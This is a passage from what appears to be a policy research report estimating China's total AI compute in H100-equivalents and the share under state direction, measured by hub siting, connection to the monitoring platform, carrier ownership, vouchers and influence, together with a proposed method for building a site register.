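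1. **Find the AI buildings.** The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers. That left four finished buildings in the other two zones.
2. **Turn cooling into power.** Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. From the type, size and number of cooling units, the researchers estimated how much heat the four buildings can remove, and so how much computing equipment they can power. The answer was 286 megawatts.
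3. **Check which buildings are running.** Coloured blurs on the rooftop fans mean that the blades were turning when the satellite passed. The researchers also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for parked cars. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were in use.
4. **Allow for empty racks.** Horinger New Area reports that about 76% of its racks are occupied. Applying that rate to the three working buildings gives 170 megawatts.
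5. **Work out the chips.** The researchers assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after they leave the factory and matched each building's opening date with Huawei's sales. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
6. **Convert to H100s.** A 910C has about 0.76 of an H100's speed and a 910B about a third. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

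The result works out to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.25 for an actual H100. It would also mean the site holds about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March, which is plausible for the company's flagship campus.

Hohhot's own figures help narrow the range. The city reports 146 EFLOPS of AI compute, or about 148,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's central estimate for Huawei's site is a little over half of that. The top of Epoch's range is nearly all of it, which would leave almost nothing for ByteDance, the state carriers and everyone else in the city. If Hohhot's count is even roughly right, Huawei's site is unlikely to have much more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

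The estimate is weakest where it depends on things the images can't show. The 76% is an average for the whole district, so Huawei's halls may be fuller or emptier. Engineers also install spare cooling, so a building may never use as much power as its roof suggests. The images also can't show whether a rack holds Ascend chips, Nvidia chips or hard drives.

Adding up individual sites would probably underestimate China's total AI compute. Epoch's researchers searched the main hubs and found only two other campuses likely to match Horinger, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu. MIIT counts 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators. If those sites held the entire official June total, they would average 42,000 H100-equivalents each, half of Horinger's capacity. Much of the total is more likely to be in smaller centres and rented halls in cities, which are much harder to identify from the air.

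Public records have a similar gap. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States from news articles, government announcements and industry reports. In their data, projects operated by Chinese companies account for 0% of all AI-related investment, after rounding. The researchers attribute such low figures to missing data, especially on projects in China. They couldn't identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which would seriously hinder any attempt to calculate the state's share this way.

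### Chips in China or chips that Chinese firms use?

Chinese companies rent a lot of compute abroad. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud company, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents, nearly half of Epoch's estimate for Horinger. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have also sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds.

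Zakaria's estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents abroad is the least certain part of his count. He started with known projects, such as a ByteDance cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, and multiplied their total to account for unreported ones. The big American cloud companies wouldn't tell him what share of their chips serves Chinese customers.

He also doubts that Chinese firms can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over that distance. This seems wrong, since all the chips for one training run can be in the same building in Johor. China's limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

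The foreign total may now be shrinking. Renting was generally legal under American rules in May 2026, but on 19 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced American technology. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) describes Washington as rushing to close the most visible gap in its controls. Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Many of the leases run for five to seven years, so it is unclear how quickly Chinese firms will lose access.

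Whether the total should include chips rented abroad depends on the question. An estimate of how much compute the state could place, monitor or requisition should count only chips inside China, but a comparison of what Chinese and American developers can train should count the rented chips too. For example, China Telecom's own 70.8 EFLOPS was 3.2% of the official total in June 2026, but would be only about 2.2% if the total included another million H100-equivalents abroad.

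### The totals side by side

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT | End of 2025 | Chips in mainland China | 1.6 million |
| Zakaria, without remote access | Early 2026 | Chips in China | 1.8 million |
| Epoch AI (implied) | End of 2025 | Chips in China | 1.9 million |
| Zakaria | Early 2026 | Chips in China and rented abroad | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) |
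| Corvino | Early 2026 | Chips needed for Chinese AI work | 2.8 million (1.9–5.6 million) |
| MIIT | June 2026 | Chips in mainland China | 2.2 million |
| MIIT | September 2026 | Chips in mainland China | 2.6 million |

The three estimates for chips inside China around the start of 2026 are within about 20% of one another. That is closer than expected given how little is known about smuggling, and it may be partly luck. Zakaria's and Epoch's counts also use much of the same chip sales data, so they are not fully independent.

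The later official totals are higher mostly because they cover later dates. Nobody has published an independent count for September 2026, and chip supply may not explain all the growth since January. The June total of 2,185 EFLOPS is therefore a safer denominator than the September one, and it has the same date as the latest figures from China Mobile and China Telecom.

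## Estimating the share under state direction

The state's share of Chinese AI compute depends on what counts as state direction. In mid-2026, almost 90% of the total was located in a hub, about 10% was owned or rented by a state carrier, and perhaps 2% was used with a compute voucher. For some other definitions, nobody outside the government has enough evidence to give a figure.

### The formula

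For any test *t*, the share is:

S(t) = Σ w(i,t) × c(i) ÷ Σ c(i)

Here c(i) is the AI compute at site *i*, and w(i,t) is the fraction of that compute that meets test *t*. If China Mobile owns a building in Hohhot and half the chips inside it, the site gets a weight of 1 for location and 0.5 for chip ownership.

Shares under different tests can't be added, because one site can meet several of them. Suppose a country had 100 EFLOPS at four sites:

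| Site | EFLOPS | In a hub | Monitored | State-owned chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State carrier's cluster | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private cloud campus | 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private training cluster | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Private site outside the hubs | 20 | No | No | No |

The three shares, 80%, 60% and 10%, add up to 150% because they overlap. The monitored and state-owned chips are all in hubs, so 80% of the compute meets at least one test. If the carrier's cluster were outside the hubs and a private cluster of the same size took its place inside them, the three shares would stay the same, but 90% of the compute would meet at least one test.

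An analyst who knows only the separate shares can put bounds on the combined share. It is at least the largest single share and at most the sum of the shares, capped at 100%. For example, a carrier share of 10% and a voucher share of 2% give a combined share of 10% to 12%.

In March 2026, more than 80% of China's AI compute was in the hubs and about 73% was connected to the national monitoring platform. These shares must overlap by at least their sum minus 100%, so at least about 53% of AI compute was both in the hubs and connected to the platform.

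### Hubs and monitored centres

Location in a hub is the easiest test to apply because the government publishes figures for the hubs. At the end of June 2026, the eight hubs had 2,140 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, almost 90% of the national total, according to Xinhua's Russian-language service. Xinhua's *Big data expo in China to showcase latest computing power, AI innovations* (2026) reported that a month later an official at the National Data Administration put the hubs' share at more than 80%, which is compatible with the earlier figure but more cautious.

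The hubs' share depends on which national total is used. Dividing their 2,140 EFLOPS by MIIT's June total of 2,185 gives 98%, which would leave almost nothing for Datong, Xining and every other site outside the hubs. The National Data Administration counted 2,400 EFLOPS for about the same date, which gives 89%. It is better to take the numerator and denominator from the same agency where possible.

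The best figure for scheduling is the capacity connected to the national monitoring and dispatch platform, which was 1,370 of 1,880 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026, according to CGTN (2026). The platform covers all ten clusters and some places outside the hubs, according to *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network*, an article reprinted by the Hunan Provincial Government (2026). The state carriers have only about a tenth of national capacity, so most of the monitored compute must belong to cities, private companies and other owners.

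The share may have fallen since. Daily News' *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, an anonymous digest, puts the platform at 1,450 of the country's 2,450 EFLOPS in July, or 59%. On those figures, the country added 570 EFLOPS in four months, while the platform added only 80. Science and Technology Daily (2026) still put the share at about 70% on 1 August, though it may have repeated the spring figure. The digest's national total matches the official one, but its figure for the platform needs a better source.

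Neither percentage measures how much compute the state can assign. An engineer at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which runs a test version of the platform, said that scheduling requires monitoring first.

### Ownership by building

Everlyn and colleagues at the consultancy SemiAnalysis tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres run by over 60 operators. In September 2026 they put their total capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, excluding about 20 gigawatts of projects with delivery dates and another 30 gigawatts of announced projects. The state carriers own a third of that capacity, or about 8 gigawatts.

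The carriers' reports support a figure of that size. China Mobile's racks for outside customers, China Telecom's rack power and China Unicom's standard racks add up to about 9.8 gigawatts. That is 29% of the 34 gigawatts that the government's national rack count implies. It would be 41% of SemiAnalysis's smaller total, so the two sources differ more on the industry's size than on the carriers' share of it.

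ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the capacity that SemiAnalysis tracks and rents nearly all of it. If all of ByteDance's space were in carrier buildings, the capacity that the carriers both own and control would fall from 33% of the national total to about 13%.

That is an extreme case. GDS and VNET, two private landlords, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026. If they also provide a third of ByteDance's existing space, the carriers can provide at most two-thirds of it, and they would control at least 20% of national capacity after subtracting ByteDance. Counting other landlords, such as Chindata, would raise that figure. Subtracting the space rented by Alibaba, Tencent and the carriers' other tenants would lower it, but there is no public list of who rents what from the carriers.

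None of these percentages is a share of AI compute, because most data-centre power serves ordinary servers. MIIT's June total of 2.2 million H100-equivalents would need about 2.8 gigawatts if the chips were all H100s, or 4.6 gigawatts at the 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus implies. That is 12% to 19% of SemiAnalysis's 24 gigawatts. All the AI chips could fit in the carriers' 8 gigawatts, or in the 16 gigawatts that belong to others, so based on the building figures alone, the carriers' share of AI compute could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. SemiAnalysis plans to add AI capacity to its model, which would make it much more useful for estimating this share.

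### Ownership by spending

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Its survey covers 13 companies:

- Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the three state carriers
- the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- the data-centre operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

The carriers' budgets allow a rough estimate of their part. China Mobile planned to spend 136.6 billion yuan on all its investments in 2026, and China Unicom planned to spend 50 billion. China Telecom spent 32.4 billion in the first half, so about 65 billion for the year is a reasonable guess. The total for the three would be about 251 billion yuan.

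Only part of that goes to computing. Computing made up about a quarter of China Mobile's budget in 2025 and 37% of China Unicom's in the first half of 2026. Applying those two rates to all three carriers gives 63 to 93 billion yuan, or 7% to 10% of Rhodium's total. The true share is probably towards the bottom of that range or below it, because the carriers' computing budgets include ordinary servers. Even if the carriers spent their entire budgets on AI, they would account for only 27% of Rhodium's total.

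Rhodium's total probably includes ByteDance. The company isn't on Rhodium's list, but Rhodium names its higher spending plan as the largest contributor to this year's growth. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half, and at the same pace they and the carriers would spend about 510 billion for the year. Huawei and the six smaller companies are unlikely to account for the remaining 420 billion in Rhodium's total. ByteDance plans to spend up to $70 billion, or about 470 billion yuan, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. If Rhodium left ByteDance out, adding that amount would cut the carriers' share to between 4% and 7%.

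The survey also omits city-owned computing centres, state power companies and private firms such as Meituan and Kuaishou. Adding the city-owned centres would raise the state's share, and adding the private firms would lower it.

Spending is a poor proxy for computing power in other ways too. Alibaba's total includes data centres abroad. China Mobile rents some of its chips, and the rent may not appear in its capital spending. A carrier that has to buy Chinese chips may get less computing power per yuan than a private company with a permit for H200s.

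### Ownership by official capacity

Dividing the carriers' published EFLOPS by MIIT's total gives the closest measure of their share of AI compute. The result depends on whether the carriers' figure includes rented and partner-owned chips, as the table shows for June 2026.

| What the numerator includes | EFLOPS | Share of 2,185 |
|---|---|---|
| China Telecom's own chips | 70.8 | 3.2% |
| The same, plus China Mobile's self-built capacity from the end of 2024 | 100.0 | 4.6% |
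| China Telecom's own chips, China Mobile's full total and China Unicom's total | 228.5 | 10.5% |
| The same, plus partners' chips connected to China Telecom's platform | 276.5 | 12.7% |

The 4.6% is a cautious minimum, since it leaves out China Unicom and everything China Mobile has built since 2024. The 10.5% is a better estimate of what the carriers own or rent. It uses a China Unicom figure from the end of 2025, but even if that company had grown by half in the following six months, the share would be only 11.5%.

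The gap between 10% of AI compute and a third of data-centre capacity is plausible because much of the carriers' space holds ordinary servers or private tenants' accelerators.

An ownership test also needs a rule for companies with mixed shareholders. China Mobile's state parent held 68.67% of the company in June 2026, according to its half-year report, and several other state companies held small stakes. If compute is counted by who controls the company, all of China Mobile's 112.7 EFLOPS goes to the state, or 5.2% of the national total. Counting only the parent's stake gives 3.5%. The control rule suits a study of state direction better, because a private shareholder with 1% of China Mobile can't decide how 1% of its chips are used.

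### Ownership by chips

A count of chips by buyer would avoid many of these problems, but the available counts are mostly by supplier. Zakaria, for example, estimated how many chips Huawei and Nvidia had supplied to China, but not how many each Chinese company had bought.

A chip's supplier is some evidence of who owns it. MLex reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent preferred Nvidia's H20 before the US restrictions of April 2025, while the carriers were moving to Chinese chips. If private companies owned all the imported and smuggled chips, Alibaba and Baidu owned everything their chip units have sold, and state bodies owned all the other Chinese chips, state bodies would own about 808,000 of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that Zakaria counts inside China, or 44%.

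The real share is probably well below 44%. Huawei's Horinger campus alone may hold around 80,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei's own cloud, and Meituan trained a model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Other errors lower the estimate, since a few state centres have Nvidia chips and one in Xining uses chips from Alibaba's T-Head. The 44% is therefore a generous scenario rather than a strict upper limit.

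Nobody publishes a total for the computing centres that cities own. If there were 100 of them averaging 1 EFLOPS, they would add less than 5 percentage points to the carriers' 10%. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that cities would need a few very large centres or several hundred small ones to bring the state's share close to half.

### Subsidised and influenced compute

The voucher budgets for Shanghai, Hangzhou, Hohhot and Beijing E-Town could support rentals equal to about 1.7% of MIIT's June total, if companies used all the money.

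Guizhou publishes actual payments, which is rarer. By March 2026 it had paid out 98.9 million yuan in vouchers to more than 190 companies, according to the provincial broadcaster. Guizhou's computing companies earned 82.4 billion yuan in 2025 alone, so vouchers covered at most about 0.1% of customers' bills, and less if the payments were spread over several years.

The share of compute that received some subsidy could have been much higher, because Guizhou's vouchers used to pay only 3% of a bill for AI compute. At that rate, 98.9 million yuan would have supported 3.3 billion yuan of rentals, equal to 4% of the 2025 revenue. In April 2026 the province raised the rate to 30% and the fund to 140 million yuan. At the new rate, the larger fund can support only 467 million yuan of rentals, less than 1% of that revenue. The amount of subsidised compute in Guizhou could therefore fall just as the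 subsidy becomes large enough to matter to customers.

Counting cheap electricity, land and loans as subsidies would greatly raise the subsidised share, which might then include most large data centres in western China. But discounts differ by province and by project, and companies rarely disclose what they receive, so there is no basis for a national figure.

Defining state direction as influence gives the most extreme results. The state's share is close to 100% if influence only requires that officials could block an owner's next purchase of foreign chips, but it can't be estimated if officials must have chosen the jobs that private chips run.

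### The range for each form

The confidence levels below are judgements about the evidence for each share, not statistical probabilities.

| Form | Test | Share of AI compute | Date | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siting | In one of the eight hubs | 80–90% | March–July 2026 | CGTN; Xinhua | High |
| Siting | Built there because of the programme | No estimate possible | – | – | – |
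| Scheduling | Connected to the monitoring platform | 59–73% | March–July 2026 | CGTN; Daily News | Medium |
| Scheduling | Open to assigned jobs without the owner's consent | No estimate possible | – | – | – |
| Ownership | Owned or rented by a state carrier | 5–13% | June 2026 | China Mobile; China Telecom | Medium |
| Ownership | Owned by any state body | 5–45% | Early to mid-2026 | Carriers; Zakaria | Low |
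| Subsidy | Rented with a voucher | 0.5–5% | 2025–2026 | City budgets; Guizhou's broadcaster | Low |
| Subsidy | Any public support | No estimate possible | – | – | – |
| Influence | Officials could block the owner's next foreign chip purchase | Close to 100% | 2026 | Import restrictions | Medium |
| Influence | Officials choose jobs on private chips | No estimate possible | – | – | – |

High confidence in the hub figure applies only to where the chips are, not to whether the state put them there.

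### Is the share rising or falling?

The hubs' share rose from 79% in August 2025 to almost 90% in June 2026. The monitored share seems to be falling or flat, probably because companies are opening centres faster than the platform can connect them. It could rise quickly if MIIT and the data administration connect a few large campuses.

The carriers' share of AI compute fell slightly in the first half of 2026. China Mobile's total and China Telecom's own chips together made up 8.7% of MIIT's national total at the end of 2025 and 8.4% six months later. The national total grew by 37% in that time. China Telecom's own capacity grew faster than that, but China Mobile's grew by only 22%. These figures leave out China Unicom, which published no EFLOPS figure for June. The carriers' share of data-centre buildings has fallen much further over a longer period, from a majority in the 2010s to a third.

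Private spending suggests that the state's share will fall further. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, expects investment by China's leading technology companies to rise from about $65 billion in 2025 to between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested 132 billion yuan in the three months to June 2026. The three carriers invested about 118 billion yuan in six months, including spending on their phone networks.

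The 2 trillion yuan draft plan for a national network could reverse the decline, but only if much of the money is new and public. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, points out that officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years when they launched guidelines for national data infrastructure in January 2025. That total presumably included private money and some spending the carriers had planned anyway.

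MIIT's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, about 7,600 more than in June 2026. If the carriers' share of new capacity matches their 7% to 10% share of spending, they would have 8% to 10% of the total in 2030. If the state also spent 400 billion yuan a year through the carriers, on top of everything in Rhodium's projection for 2026, they would account for a little over a third of new investment and have about 30% of AI compute by 2030. Both estimates assume that every company gets the same computing power per yuan.

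The lower path currently looks more likely. China Mobile is cutting its total investment, and the government hasn't adopted the draft. Rhodium also expects state-led investment to focus on chipmaking rather than AI developers. That would add little to the state's share of ownership, but it could increase officials' influence over which companies get Chinese chips.

### A procedure others could repeat

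An outside team could improve on these ranges by building a register of sites. Richardson and colleagues provide a useful model. They recorded 26 variables for each project, kept the source of each fact and published the data. They also weighted projects by investment, which raised the share operated by American companies from 18% by number of projects to 48% by total value.

As a shortcut, they first labelled well-known cloud companies, including the three state carriers, as operators wherever those names appeared, then checked each case by hand. A team studying the state's share in China should instead leave each company's role blank until it has checked the case. Otherwise, a data hall that ByteDance rents from China Mobile could be recorded as state-operated before anyone has looked for the tenant.

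The procedure could have seven steps:

1. Choose a date, a territory and a precision. The end of June and the end of December work best because the carriers and MIIT publish figures for both. The first register should cover only mainland China and 16-bit speeds.
2. List the sites. The team should try to identify all 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators, which must hold at least 520,000 between them, and then take a random sample of smaller ones. Each cluster of chips gets its own row, even if several share a building.
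3. Record the owner of the building, the owner of the chips, the operator and the main user in separate columns, with a source and a date for each.
4. Search tenders and company filings. Tenders can reveal the chip type, supplier and buyer, and filings can separate a carrier's own chips from rented ones.
5. Match leases to tenants. Landlords' reports may describe a large customer without naming it, so the team should compare dates, locations and power with environmental permits and tenants' announcements. It should count space only after the landlord has delivered it.
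6. Check the power and activity of large sites by satellite, as Epoch AI did at Horinger.
7. Calculate the share under each test, with a low and a high figure for unknown owners, and publish the register so that others can correct it.

Three sites show what the rows might look like. The Gui'an figure comes from Guizhou's broadcaster, and the Horinger figure from Epoch AI's satellite study.

| Site | Building owner | Chip owner | Operator | Main user | AI compute (EFLOPS) |
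|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom park, Gui'an | State | Unknown | Probably state | Unknown | Up to about 20 |
| Huawei campus, Horinger | Private | Private | Private | Unknown | About 80 |
| State carrier's centre, Xining | State | Probably state | State | Unknown | Unknown |

The Gui'an park has more than 20 EFLOPS of computing power, about 11% of Guizhou's total. The broadcaster's report doesn't make clear whether China Telecom owns all the chips or tenants own some of them, so ownership can't be confirmed without a tender or lease.

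The rule for classifying compute with unknown owners can change the result more than any other choice. Suppose a register covers 2,000 EFLOPS, of which 300 belong to the state, 900 to private companies and 800 to owners the team can't identify. The state's share is 15% if all the unknown owners are private and 55% if they are all state bodies. Dividing the unknown compute in the same proportion as the known compute gives 25%.

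The team should publish all three numbers, not just the 25%, which is based on the assumption that state and private owners are equally easy to identify. State companies publish tenders and annual reports, while ByteDance publishes much less, so private companies probably own a larger share of the unknown compute than of the known compute. In Richardson and colleagues' data, 53% of projects had no identified operator, but these projects made up 36% of the total value. Concentrating on the largest sites should therefore reduce the unknown share fairly quickly.

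Sampling also adds error. If 30 out of 100 randomly chosen small sites of similar size were state-owned, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. It would be wider if a few sites in the sample were much bigger than the rest.

Provincial totals provide a final check. The Jiangsu Provincial Government reports that the province had 284 data centres at the end of 2025, with 65.51 EFLOPS of AI compute and 88.29 EFLOPS of compute in total. A register that listed 100 EFLOPS of AI compute there for the same date would probably have counted something twice. Guizhou reports more than 420,000 AI chips and about 172 EFLOPS of AI compute, or about 0.41 PFLOPS per chip. That is 42% of an H100's speed, which is plausible for a mix of older Nvidia chips and Chinese ones.

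### Hidden chips and double counting

Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 equals about 650 EFLOPS. If MIIT's June total missed all of them and private companies owned them all, the carriers' share would fall from 10.5% to 8.1%. If state bodies secretly owned them all instead, the carriers and those bodies would together hold 31%. The second case is very unlikely, because private companies are known to buy smuggled chips, but even a small group of secret state clusters could matter in a count this uncertain.

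State bodies may also hide chips for reasons other than smuggling. A military computing centre has no reason to publish its size, and MIIT doesn't say whether its total covers such sites. A city-owned centre might prefer not to mention Nvidia chips now that state-funded projects are supposed to use Chinese ones. Satellite images could reveal a large building of either kind, but a few hundred chips inside an ordinary office or university would be very hard to find.

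Double counting is easier to correct. If a city company rented 5 EFLOPS to China Mobile and also connected it to China Telecom's platform, all three companies could report it, and adding their figures would give 15 EFLOPS. The register would list the 5 EFLOPS once, with the city company as chip owner and China Mobile as operator.

China Telecom's partners had 48 EFLOPS connected to its platform in June 2026. The carriers' combined figure would be 228.5 EFLOPS if the other two carriers' totals also included all of that capacity, and 276.5 EFLOPS if they included none of it. Double counting between the platforms adds only about 2 percentage points of uncertainty to the estimate of the state's share. Far more uncertainty comes from not knowing who owns some of the chips, especially those in city-owned centres and rented halls.
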